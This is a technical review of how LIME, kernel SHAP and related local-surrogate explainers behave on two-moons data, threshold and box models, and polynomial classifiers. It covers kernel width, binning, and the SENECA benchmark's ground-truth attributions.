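More features make this worse, because LIME's default kernel width grows with the number of features. With ten features, the centre of the weighted samples lies 15 per cent of the way from the mean to the input. With thirty, it lies less than 6 per cent of the way, so LIME is more or less explaining the average input.

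The library's option to centre the samples on the input removes the pull towards the mean but leaves the spread at 0.73, which is still wide for a boundary that turns this often. Widely spread samples can even cover two boundaries at once. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) has an example in which one class forms a band between two regions of the other. Only the feature that runs across the band matters, yet near the band's edges LIME gives that feature markedly different attributions at kernel widths of 1 and 2. This is probably because the wider kernel averages the rise at one edge with the fall at the other.

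Kernel SHAP's samples on two moons are arranged differently from LIME's. With two features there are four masks. Keeping only the first feature produces points on the vertical line through the input, and keeping only the second produces points on the horizontal line. The other two masks give the input and the background data. The attributions depend only on the classifier's average output in these places, so the boundary could tilt elsewhere without changing them. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) plotted the samples of LIME, kernel SHAP and four other explainers for one input on half-moons, and the six plots have little in common. They conclude, as the LEAF paper does, that the explanations are generally not comparable.

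### Fidelity inside a ball

To put a number on what the plots showed, Laugel and colleagues defined the local fidelity of a surrogate s at an input x as

LocalFid(x, s) = Acc(b(z), s(z)) over points z drawn uniformly from a ball around x,

where b is the black-box model and Acc is a measure of accuracy. They express the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance from x to the farthest point in the dataset. Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, which is the chance that a random point of the positive class gets a higher output from the surrogate than a random point of the negative class. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves.

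For all three inputs, LIME's fidelity was significantly worse in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a local method. A large ball contains most of both crescents, and a single straight line ranks most of those points correctly. A small ball contains only one stretch of the boundary. If that stretch is vertical and the surrogate's line is horizontal, the surrogate ranks points by height when the class depends only on horizontal position, so its AUC is about 0.5.

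However, when the AUC is computed from the surrogate's continuous output, as is usual, it depends on the direction of the surrogate's line but not its position, because adding a constant to the output moves the line without changing the AUC. A line that misses the ball entirely can therefore still have an AUC of 1.

### Moving the samples to the boundary

Laugel and colleagues argue that a surrogate meant to follow the boundary needs samples from both sides of it, so they propose sampling in a different place. Their method, Local Surrogate, has four steps.

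1. Draw points in a ball around the input and enlarge the ball until it contains a point that the black-box model puts in another class. This search is called Growing Spheres. The point it finds lies close to the nearest stretch of boundary.
2. Draw a fixed number of points uniformly from a second ball, centred on that boundary point. Its radius (0.3 in their experiments) sets how local the explanation is.
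3. Get the black-box model's labels for these points.
4. Fit the surrogate to the labels, without distance weights.

They compared it with default LIME and with LIME whose kernel width they tuned for each dataset, on two moons and four real datasets. The table gives the average local fidelity.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
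| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Local Surrogate's fidelity also varied least from input to input on every dataset. On the credit data, its standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for default LIME and 0.18 for tuned LIME.

The paper gives two different radii for the first row: 0.2 for two moons in the text, and 0.05 for everything in the table's caption. The value in the text is probably right. In the standard construction, the crescents are half-circles of radius 1 that are at least 0.5 apart, so before noise is added every point is at least 0.25 from the line midway between them. A radius of 0.05 would mean balls of about 0.15 at most, too small to reach that line.

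On two moons, tuning the width helps LIME nearly as much as moving the samples does. Laugel and colleagues' method, Local Surrogate, gains 0.08 to 0.18 over default LIME and 0.01 to 0.15 over the tuned version, though they claim the first range for both. Their claim that the problem is more than a badly set parameter therefore rests on the real datasets, where tuning gained at most 0.03. The measure also somewhat favors Local Surrogate, because it scores surrogates on points drawn uniformly from a ball, which is also how Local Surrogate draws its training points. LEAF's tests did the reverse and drew their points by LIME's scheme.

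The remedy describes the boundary nearest to the input, even when that boundary is far away, and the scores don't reflect this drawback. If the model rejects a loan applicant by a wide margin, the coefficients show which features matter for someone on the borderline, who may have little in common with the applicant. That is useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have to change, but much less useful to one who wants to know how the model treats people like them. Which boundary point is nearest also depends on how one scales the features. Poyiadzi and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the method, add that it's unclear how large the second ball should be, and that one boundary point may not be enough when the boundary lies on several sides of the input.

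### Why a narrower kernel often fails

The tuned width on two moons was 0.5. By the formula above, this width moves the centre of the weighted samples to 0.8x and shrinks their spread to 0.45, so it makes sense that it helped. One might expect a width of 0.1 to help more, and to work on any dataset.

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) tried this with a random forest trained on the 13-feature wine dataset, with binning off. At a width of 0.1, all of LIME's coefficients were zero. Nearly all the weight had landed on the input itself, which LIME includes among its samples, and a single point can't determine a slope. For an input at the centre of the data, the 5,000 random samples together carry less than a billionth of the input's own weight. The ridge penalty, which has little effect at ordinary widths, then outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient to zero. *GLIME* (2023)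 makes the more general point that weighting can't make an explanation local when the samples aren't local.

*OptiLIME* (2020) seems to contradict this, because its surrogate fit better as the kernel narrowed, though the explanations became less stable. But that experiment used a toy dataset with a single feature. With one feature, the samples keep about a tenth of their total weight at a width of 0.1, which leaves plenty to fit. So whether narrowing works depends mostly on the number of features, which would also explain why tuning helped so much on two moons and so little elsewhere.

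Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which draws samples from a bell curve centred on the input, with the chosen width as its spread, and counts them all equally instead of weighting them. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the black-box model's gradient at the input, if it has one there. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. For a small neural network, s-LIME reached 0.97 against LIME's 0.72 on diabetes data, and 0.79 against 0.31 on COMPAS. For random forests, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.62 against 0.58 on the diabetes data and 0.30 for both methods on COMPAS. They chose the best width for each method separately, so the two scores in a pair may describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

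The result for random forests matters here because the two-moons classifier was a random forest. A forest's output is constant inside small boxes and jumps at their edges, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and s-LIME returns zeros once the width is small enough. Gaudel and colleagues concede that such an explanation, though mathematically consistent, is useless. They recommend a larger width or a rule-based surrogate.

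### Neighbourhoods with only one class

Deep inside a crescent, a small ball around the input contains only one class. If the surrogate trains on class labels, the best linear fit is a constant, so the explanation gives every feature zero weight. If it trains on probabilities from a smooth model, the fit still has a slope, but when the boundary is curved, the slope may not point towards the nearest stretch. Sokol and colleagues therefore require samples from more than one class, or at least with clearly different probabilities, and note that a sampler may not produce them when the boundary is far away.

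The AUC is also undefined in these balls, because it compares pairs of points from different classes and the balls contain no such pairs. Accuracy is still defined there, but it is uninformative. Laugel and colleagues list a radius too small to reach the boundary among the problems they had yet to solve.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) ensures that the surrogate's training set contains both classes. It scatters points around the input and runs an adversarial attack on each, searching for the smallest change that flips the predicted class. A second attack starts from the result and flips the class back. This leaves two points close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and a logistic regression trained on all such pairs serves as the surrogate. Across six datasets and three kinds of neural network, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 combinations, ahead of LIME and several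 of its variants, including GLIME. Using many boundary points partly addresses the worry that one is not enough, but all the searches start near the same input, so they will tend to end on the same stretch of boundary. The gradient-based attacks also wouldn't work on a random forest. ABLE shares the main drawback of Local Surrogate, because it too describes the boundary rather than the surroundings of the input.

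### Surrogates that bend

Even with better samples, a linear surrogate can't follow a curved boundary. Sokol and colleagues compared a ridge regression with a small decision tree as surrogates for a random forest, at one point from a two-moons dataset. The regression gave coefficients of −1.10 and 0.69 for the probability of the blue class, and the line where its prediction equals 0.5 put part of the red crescent on the wrong side. The tree predicted blue if the first feature is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609, and red if the second is at most 0.609 and the first is between 0.295 and 0.528. In the plot, the tree follows the nearby boundary much more closely than the regression does. However, the comparison covers one hand-picked point and has no fidelity score, and it favors the tree because a random forest's regions, like a tree's, have edges parallel to the axes.

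Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested a bending surrogate on a larger scale. Their method, HF-LIME, changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It samples directly around the input by choosing a random direction and then a distance, with the distances distributed to match LIME's kernel, so the samples need no weights. It then fits a spline model built from hinges, which are functions such as max(0, x − t) that stay flat up to a knot t and then rise in a straight line. They ran it on five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths, and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's output and the predicted probability.

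HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. Almost three-quarters of this improvement came from better sampling rather than from the surrogate's ability to bend. In the same comparison, LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but a linear surrogate, had an error 47 per cent lower than LIME's.

What the splines add depends on the classifier. At LIME's default width they reduced LEMON's error by 27 to 48 per cent for random forests. For neural networks the reduction was between 4 and 26 per cent on four datasets, and on the fifth, breast cancer, the error rose from 0.228 to 0.287. (LIME's error in that last case was 0.985. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 could not have done worse than 0.5, so LIME's line must have run far outside the range of probabilities.)

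A surrogate can have a low error in this test without having found a boundary. For naive Bayes on the breast cancer data, both LEMON and HF-LIME had an error of 0.001 at the default width. Most likely, the predicted probability barely changes across the neighbourhood, in which case a constant would have done as well.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's weighted samples, rewrite it as a small neural network in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, and train that network further to match the black-box model. The black box in their tests was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table shows R² for five of their eight datasets. The last column shows GLIME, which keeps the linear surrogate but improves the samples.

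| Dataset | LIME, linear | LIME, tree | Neural decision tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets and lost on Ames Housing. GLIME beat the neural tree on Ames Housing and breast cancer, so a linear surrogate with well-placed samples can still do better. The most impressive score, 0.960, is for predicting house prices, a task with no classes and therefore no decision boundary. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between repeated runs. On the digits data, their average cosine similarity was 0.816, against 0.980 for linear LIME.

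### Whether a better fit is still readable

A linear surrogate has one coefficient per feature, and the user sees them all. A nonlinear surrogate contains more information than that, and the methods differ in what they do with the rest.

HF-LIME produces one number per feature by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve that feature. This can lose the change in slope that the hinges were meant to capture. Suppose the surrogate contains 3·max(0, x − 5) + 1·max(0, 5 − x). Its slope is 3 to the right of 5 and −1 to the left, but adding the coefficients gives 4, which is not the slope on either side and is the same wherever the input lies. In the conference version of the paper, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) write that the spline model is about as interpretable as a linear one. They cite an earlier spline-based variant of LIME in support, but did not test the claim on readers.

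Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also claim readability without a user study. They argue that one can follow an input from the root of the neural tree to a leaf and read off the rule, but the gradual splits make this doubtful. With their settings, and features scaled from 0 to 1, an input that exceeds a threshold by 0.1 initially counts as 0.1, where an ordinary tree would record 1. Every input therefore belongs partly to every leaf, and further training may or may not sharpen the splits. When they compute an attribution as the gradient of the neural tree, the user gets a list of slopes, as with LIME. This list may be more accurate than LIME's, but it doesn't show where the boundary turns.

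Of the three, only the ordinary tree lets a user read its bends directly, as rules like those for the two moons. But its fit is much less dependable. On the diabetes data its R² was 0.562, compared with 0.886 for a plain linear surrogate, presumably because the neural network was close to linear there and a tree can only approximate a slope with a series of steps.

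## Step functions and boxes, where LIME's default bins hide the boundary

By default, LIME bins feature values and fits its surrogate only to whether each value falls in the same bin as the explained input's. With this setting, it can't produce lines like those on two moons. The binning can hide even the simplest boundary, a single threshold on a single feature. Decision trees and random forests are built entirely from such thresholds.

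### A threshold at 0.6

Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predicts class 1 above 0.6 and class 0 below. The quartiles cut the feature at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For the input 0.55, samples between 0.5 and 0.75 get the code 1, and samples from the other three bins get 0. Because this code is the regression's only input, the regression matches each group's average output exactly, and the coefficient is the difference between the two averages.

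Between 0.5 and 0.75, the share of values above 0.6 is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. In the other three bins the average outputs are 0, 0 and 1, which makes 0.333 overall. The coefficient is therefore 0.6 − 0.333 = +0.267, ignoring ridge shrinkage and sampling noise. (This assumes even draws inside each bin. The library's cut-off bell curve puts about 65 per cent of the third bin's samples above 0.6, so its coefficient would be about +0.31.)

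The input 0.65 lies in the same bin, so it gets the same coefficient, although the model puts it in the other class. For both inputs, the user sees that a value between 0.50 and 0.75 raises the probability of class 1 by 0.27. The same calculation gives the coefficients for the other bins.

| Input | Model's class | LIME's coefficient for class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.533 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | +0.267 |
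| 0.6 to 0.75 | 1 | +0.267 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | +0.800 |

The model's output jumps at 0.6, but the coefficient stays the same there and jumps at 0.5 and 0.75, where the output doesn't change. A user could easily mistake those two values for thresholds in the model, but they are only quartiles of the data.

The sign of the coefficient isn't reliable either. If the model's threshold moves from 0.6 to 2/3, a third of the input's bin belongs to class 1, the same share as in the other bins combined. The coefficient is then zero, and the model's only feature seems irrelevant. With a threshold of 0.7, an input at 0.72 belongs to class 1 but gets a coefficient of −0.13.

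Kernel SHAP has no bins and does distinguish the two inputs. With the data as background, the average output is 0.4, so the Shapley value is −0.4 at 0.55 and +0.6 at 0.65. But the value is also −0.4 at 0.05, so it shows which side of the boundary an input is on but not how far it is from the boundary.

### Why changing the kernel width does not help

With one feature, every sample inside the input's bin has weight 1, and every sample outside it has weight exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. Changing ν multiplies all the outside weights by the same number, which leaves the outside group's average at 0.333. Samples at 0.01 and 0.76 count equally at any width, so narrowing the kernel can't make the fit favor the outside samples closer to the input.

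A very small kernel width changes the output only because of the ridge penalty. This penalty shrinks the coefficient by about 0.1 per cent at the default width of 0.75, but from 0.267 to about 0.004 at a width of 0.2.

With several features, the general formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived for default LIME shows what the width can and can't do. After some rearranging, the formula for feature j reads

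βⱼ = (weighted mean output over samples that share the input's bin on feature j) − (weighted mean output over samples that do not).

The kernel width affects these means only by changing how much weight the other features' distant bins get. If the model is additive, the other features contribute the same amount to both means and cancel out. So adjusting the width is as useless for a sum of thresholds on twenty features as it is for a threshold on one feature.

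### What the theorems prove about linear functions

Garreau and von Luxburg proved their results in two steps. *Explaining the Explainer* treats a simplified LIME. The model is linear, with slope aⱼ for feature j. The samples come from a bell curve with the same spread σ in every feature, the bins are its exact quartiles, and there is no ridge penalty. The weights depend on the actual distance between sample and input, not on the codes. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach

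βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)).

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples inside the input's bin, and θⱼ is the variance of the weighted bell curve times the difference between its heights at the bin's edges (upper minus lower). The whole expression works out to aⱼ times the difference between the feature's weighted means inside and outside the bin (inside minus outside).

So each coefficient is proportional to the slope, but by a factor that differs between features. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, about −4.1 for x₂, and zero for the rest. These are the right features with the right signs, but the model's two slopes are equally steep, so the coefficient vector points about 25 degrees away from the boundary normal.

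The factor is zero when the weighted samples centre on the middle of the input's bin, because the curve is then equally high at both edges. If μ is the mean of the data, m the middle of the bin and ξ the input's value, this happens when

ν² = σ²(ξ − m)/(m − μ).

A kernel width that cancels a feature exists only if the middle of the input's bin lies between the mean and the input. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the bin just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.674, so the explanation of an input at 0.5 loses this feature at a width of 0.69, however steep the slope. By the same formula, about a quarter of all values have some width that cancels the feature. In the experiment with 10x₁ − 10x₂, reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation but left x₁ in it, so the cause wasn't a kernel too narrow to fit anything.

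The later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the default weights, any bins and any model with bounded output. It still leaves out the ridge penalty and feature selection, and it assumes continuous features and an input inside the range of the training data. For a linear function, the coefficient is again the slope times a difference of means, but it no longer depends on the kernel width, so the choice of width can no longer make a feature's coefficient zero.

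The number of bins can change LIME's coefficients. Suppose a function has slope 1 in a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. With four quartile bins, the coefficient is −0.5, −0.167, +0.167 or +0.5, depending on which bin contains the input. Its sign therefore shows whether the input lies above or below the median, not whether the function rises. With five bins, the function's mean in the middle bin equals its mean across the other four, so an input in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10. For an input near the middle of the data, going from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero.

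Five bins would be ideal for the threshold at 0.6, because the threshold would then fall on a bin edge. LIME would give the input 0.55 a weight of −0.5 and the input 0.65 a weight of +0.75. But five bins also hide a slope at 0.55, so someone who doesn't know the model can't tell how many bins to choose.

For models that are neither linear nor additive, the kernel width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a smooth regression model trained on wine data, and the coefficient of one feature changed sign. They call this worrying and recommend large widths. They also write that all coefficients go to zero as the width does. This happens in the software because of its ridge penalty, but it doesn't follow from their formula. Without the penalty, the coefficient of feature j approaches the average output in the input's own cell (the box formed by its bins on all features) minus the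 average output in the cells that differ from it only in feature j.

If a bounded model ignores a feature, LIME's coefficient for that feature approaches zero at every width. LIME samples each feature independently, so the samples that share the input's bin on the ignored feature have the same mix of other values as those that don't, and the model's mean output is the same for both groups. But a zero coefficient is not evidence that the model ignores a feature, as the threshold at 2/3 shows.

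### Boxes and trees

A rule such as "x₁ above 0.75 and x₂ above 0.75" marks out a box. Suppose a model returns 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere, and the box fits within a single cell of LIME's grid. Let I be the chance that a sample in that cell falls in the box, D the number of features on which the input's bin differs from the box's, and d the number of features. With four bins per feature, w = exp(−1/2ν²) and s = 1 + 3w, Garreau and von Luxburg's result is

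- βⱼ = I · w^D / s^(d−1) if the input shares the box's bin on feature j,
- βⱼ = −I · w^(D−1) / (3s^(d−1)) if it does not.

The step function with its threshold at 0.6 is the sum of two boxes. The box from 0.6 to 0.75 contributes 0.6 and the box from 0.75 to 1 contributes −1/3, which gives +0.267 again.

For two evenly spread features and the rule above, the default width makes w about 0.64. An input at (0.9, 0.9), inside the box, gets a coefficient of 0.34 for both features. An input at (0.9, 0.1) gets 0.22 for x₁ and −0.11 for x₂, even though no small change to either feature would alter the prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect when they trained a small tree on a function with a single bump. Inputs far from the bump still got a large coefficient for the feature whose value fell within the bump's range. They consider this an artifact that may mislead users.

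The value 0.22 is wrong as a description of the nearby boundary, but it makes sense as a contribution, because the input meets one of the rule's two conditions and fails the other, and the signs show which condition it meets. But an input at (0.9, 0.7) gets the same numbers as one at (0.9, 0.1), although x₂ would have to rise by only 0.05 to flip the prediction at (0.9, 0.7) and by 0.65 at (0.9, 0.1).

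A decision tree is a sum of boxes, one for each leaf, with each box multiplied by its leaf's output. LIME's coefficients for a sum of functions are the sums of its coefficients for each function, so the box formula extends to trees and random forests once their boxes are cut along LIME's grid. On trees of depth three, the formula matched the LIME software's average output over 100 runs.

Garreau and von Luxburg expect the artifacts to be less visible with many features. Judging by the formula, the boxes also become less visible. With ten features and a model that is positive in only one cell, an input inside that cell gets a coefficient of about 0.000007 for each feature, because almost none of LIME's samples land there. A leaf that uses two or three features is much easier to detect, since it extends across all the bins of the other features.

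### The case for bins

Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that people reason in ranges, which would explain why LIME uses bins despite these results. "High sugar content" is a more natural idea than "70 g of sugar per 100 g". A customer can also check and dispute "age over 50" more easily than a coefficient of 0.3 per standard deviation of age. They call the set of such statements an interpretable representation, and point out that it determines which question an explanation answers. With bins, the question is how much it matters that the value lies in this range rather than another.

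LIME's coding loses information in two steps. Binning makes all values within a range identical. LIME then codes the input's own bin as 1 and every other bin as 0, so "too low" and "too high" become the same value. Even with perfectly placed bin edges, this second step can hide a boundary. If one neighbouring bin belongs to the input's class and the other doesn't, the regression can use only the classifier's average output across them.

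For a tabular feature, a 0 can mean any value in three bins, and LIME picks one at random. Text doesn't have this problem, because LIME deletes specific words and each code corresponds to exactly one altered sentence. This may be why theoretical results for LIME are more favorable outside tabular data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) concludes that LIME gives meaningful explanations of simple decision trees and linear models on text. For image classifiers with smooth outputs, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients, which add up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

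Sokol and Flach also show that the coefficients depend on how many samples fall in each bin. In the example with the threshold at 0.6, suppose the sampler drew from the top bin four times as often as from each of the two lowest. The average outside the input's bin would rise from 0.333 to 0.667, and the coefficient would fall from +0.267 to −0.067. Someone who controls the sampling can therefore change an explanation without changing the model or the bins.

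They also claim that samples sharing no bin with the input affect only the intercept. That would be true if the regression fitted no intercept, but LIME's fits one. In the one-feature example, these samples supply the 0.333 that LIME subtracts.

### Letting the model place the cuts

Sokol and Flach propose choosing the bin edges based on the model's predictions. They measure a set of bins by its impurity, which is zero when every bin contains a single class. For the threshold at 0.6, the four quartile bins have an average impurity of 0.12, while splitting at 0.6 gives two bins with zero impurity. With that split, LIME's coefficient would be −1 at 0.55 and +1 at 0.65, and the explanation would include the true threshold.

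Sokol and Flach compared quartile bins with the cells of decision trees on four datasets. On the Boston house prices, a tree needed 80 leaves to beat the quartile grid, which had 441 cells containing data. On diabetes data, the tree needed 224 leaves against 428 cells. The comparison favours the trees, because they were fitted to the same labels used to score them, while quartiles are computed without labels. The labels also came from the datasets rather than from a black-box model. Sokol and Flach argue that this makes no difference, which is probably true for comparing two ways of dividing data, but the experiment didn't test any explanations.

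In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, the journal version, Sokol and Flach (2024) recommend at most three bins per feature, with edges based on the model's predictions. Three are enough because LIME's binary encoding merges all the bins except the input's own. Users of the LIME library can do this by writing their own binning class and passing it labels. But a single set of edges for the whole dataset may still be wrong near a particular input. Sokol and Flach compare reusing one set for every input to cutting up one photograph and applying the same outlines to another.

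A surrogate decision tree learns its own cuts near each input. *LIMEtree* (2020) suggests that this may make separate bins unnecessary for tabular data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested tree surrogates of this kind in 2026 and got uneven results on smooth models, as described above.

### What is lost when the bins are off

When the bins are switched off, LIME fits a straight line, which locates the threshold at 0.6 almost exactly for nearby inputs. With enough samples at the default width, the line for the input 0.55 crosses 0.5 at a feature value of 0.604, and the line for 0.65 crosses it at 0.600, so both surrogates put their input in the right class. For an input at 0.9, the crossing moves to 0.55, so the estimate gets worse farther from the threshold.

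*LIMEtree* nevertheless calls LIME without bins a fragile procedure and warns that removing them changes what the explanations mean. The user gets a slope instead of a statement about a range, and a slope can't describe the effect of a feature such as blood pressure, which should be neither too low nor too high. Suppose the model predicts "healthy" when a feature is between 0.25 and 0.75. For an input at 0.5, the rise on one side and the fall on the other cancel, so the slope is zero. With quartile bins, the same input gets a coefficient of +0.67, which correctly shows that its value favours "healthy".

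## Polynomial classifiers, scored against the slope at the nearest boundary point

A threshold or a box has edges parallel to the axes, so only one feature matters at each edge. When a classifier multiplies its features or raises them to powers, its boundary is curved, and several features can matter at once, in proportions that change along the curve. The boundary normal is still easy to compute by hand, because it is the gradient of a polynomial.

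*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) presents SENECA, a benchmark built on this idea. Explainers are usually judged by whether the explanation leads to the same decision as the black-box model. Guidotti objects that an explanation can pass that check and still give the wrong reasons. SENECA therefore generates transparent classifiers, for which the correct explanation can be worked out. For attributions, the test has four steps.

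1. Generate a random formula f. The classifier predicts the positive class wherever f is above zero.
2. For each input, find the nearest point on the boundary.
3. Compute the gradient of f at that point and take it as the ground truth.
4. Let the explainer query the classifier, and compute the cosine similarity between its attribution and the ground truth.

### A product of two features

Suppose a classifier has the score ab − 1, so it predicts the positive class when ab is greater than 1. At a = 3, b = 0.5, the score is 0.5, so the prediction is positive. To flip it, b alone would have to fall by 0.17, or a alone by 1. The nearest boundary point is about (2.98, 0.335). The gradient of ab is (b, a), which is (0.335, 2.98) at that point, so b matters about nine times as much as a.

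With (0, 0) as the background for kernel SHAP, masking either feature makes the product zero. The score is therefore −1 when at least one feature is masked and 0.5 when both are kept. The Shapley values split this rise of 1.5 equally, at 0.75 each, and their cosine similarity with the ground truth is 0.78.

That score means little, because equal attributions can't score below 0.71 on this classifier when both features are positive, however lopsided the gradient is. At the mirror-image input (−3, −0.5), the product is again 1.5 and the Shapley values are again 0.75 each, but both features now have to rise towards zero to flip the prediction. The gradient at the nearest boundary point is (−0.335, −2.98), so the similarity is −0.78. Kernel SHAP's average score over the two inputs is therefore zero, even when the Shapley values are computed exactly.

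The same thing happens on a linear score. For 2a − b, the Shapley values at (0.1, 1) have a similarity of 0.61 with the normal. At (−0.1, −1) they are (−0.2, 1), and the similarity is −0.61. A feature's contribution changes sign when its value crosses the background value, but its slope on a linear score stays the same.

A fair objection to SENECA is therefore that Shapley values were never meant to equal this gradient. Kernel SHAP counts removing a and removing b as one removal each, although removing a moves the input by 3 and removing b moves it by 0.5. Sarpong and Commey describe locality in general as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for nearby cases. Kernel SHAP assumes that an input is still near enough when its features are moved all the way to their background values.

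However, dividing each Shapley value by the change in its feature makes the comparison fairer. The result is (0.25, 1.5), which has a similarity of 0.999 with the ground truth, and the division works equally well at the mirror-image input. For a product and a background of (0, 0), it always recovers the direction of the gradient at the input. Here that gradient is (0.5, 3), a ratio of 6 instead of the ground truth's 9, because the input is not quite on the boundary. The division does less well on powers because it gives the average slope between the background and the input. Between 0 and 2, the average slope of a³ is 4, but the slope at 2 is 12.

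LIME doesn't automatically do better, even though people often describe it as the method that estimates slopes. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution and LIME explains the score. With default bins and many samples, the coefficients of a and b are both

(4/3) · mₐ · m_b · (1 − w) / (1 + 3w),

where mₐ and m_b are the average values in the input's two bins, and w is the weight factor for one differing bin. The formula treats the two features alike, so the coefficients are equal for every input, at about 0.07 here. Default LIME therefore gets the same 0.78 and −0.78 as kernel SHAP. Without bins, the weighted samples centre on 0.47 times the input, and the fitted slopes are 0.47 × (0.5, 3). Their similarity with the ground truth is 0.999. As on the linear score, the bins matter more than the choice between the two methods.

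### How firm the ground truth is

SENECA's ground truth also has weaknesses, one of which is that it depends on the units of the features. Suppose someone measures a in units six times as large, so that the input becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the boundary becomes the curve where the product is 1/6. The classifier makes the same predictions, and the Shapley values are still 0.75 each. But the nearest boundary point now lies on the diagonal, where the slope is the same for both features, so the similarity rises from 0.78 to 1 even though the explanation is no better.

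An input may have more than one nearest point on a curved boundary. For the input (3, 3), the nearest boundary points are (2.618, 0.382) and (0.382, 2.618), which are equally far away. At the first, b matters about seven times as much as a, and at the second the reverse is true. The two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.29. A tiny increase in a makes the first point the nearest, and a tiny increase in b makes the second the nearest, so an explainer that gives nearly identical inputs nearly identical explanations must be wrong for at least one of them.

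Descriptions of SENECA's formulas disagree. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) calls the classifiers linear, while Rahnama describes a polynomial whose terms can include sines and cosines. The Python library teex, whose developers credit the procedure to Guidotti, also calls them linear, but its code adds up one random term per feature. Half the time the term applies an operation to that feature alone, such as a square, a cube, a square root, a logarithm or a tangent. Otherwise it combines the feature with a second one by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or exponentiation. The result is usually not linear, and often not strictly a polynomial. Piaggesi and colleagues' results also rule out flat boundaries. The logistic regressions they trained to imitate the classifiers got only 73 to 78 per cent of the labels right on average, when they should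 get nearly all of them right if the boundaries were flat.

The teex library only approximates the nearest boundary point. It draws random points and finds the one in the other class that is closest to the input. It then finds the drawn point in the input's own class that is closest to that one, and takes the gradient there. With two features and plenty of points, this second point is near the boundary. With 16 features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, even the nearest of 2,000 points is typically about 3 standard deviations from the input, so the gradient may describe a different part of the boundary.

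After that, the library rescales the gradients. For each feature, the smallest slope among the inputs in the batch becomes −1 and the largest becomes 1, so the ground truth for one input depends on which other inputs the user requests. In an example from the teex documentation page *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* ("g.t." stands for ground truth), the first input in a set of 100 has the ground truth (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30). When the user requests only the first ten inputs, it becomes (1, 1, 1, −1), and when the user requests that input alone, it becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). The last two have a similarity of only 0.5, so no explainer could score well against both.

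The rescaling can also lose signs. The same code would assign (1, 1) to 2a − b for every input because the formula's slopes never vary, even though b lowers the score. Rahnama reports (1, −1) as SENECA's ground truth for this formula. The signs are right, but the proportions are wrong because the derivative is (2, −1). Using the raw gradient would be safer.

SENECA's other generator produces classifiers based on decision trees. The ground truth is the rule that the input satisfies, such as "a between 0.2 and 0.6", and the score depends on how well the explanation's bounds match the rule's. Piaggesi and colleagues score a bound that is off by δ as 1/(1 + δ²), whereas Guidotti's original measure was all or nothing. An ordinary decision tree trained on the black box's answers did best in their test, as they expected, because it has the same structure as the ground truth. LIME and kernel SHAP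 return no bounds, so this generator doesn't test them.

### The 2025 re-test

Piaggesi and colleagues used SENECA to promote their own explainer, ILLUME. ILLUME trains a neural network that gives each input its own linear map into a new set of features, then fits a single logistic regression to those features. Combining an input's map with the regression's coefficients gives one weight per original feature.

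They varied the number of features from 4 to 64, of which at most 16 were informative. For each number, they generated five formula-based classifiers and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier, using the classifiers themselves as black boxes. They used kernel SHAP, and LIME's scores are for the best of four sample sizes (100, 300, 1,000 and 5,000). The table gives the average cosine similarity with the ground truth.

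| Informative + uninformative features | LIME | Kernel SHAP | ILLUME | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 0.588 | 0.275 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.476 | 0.217 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.181 | 0.107 |
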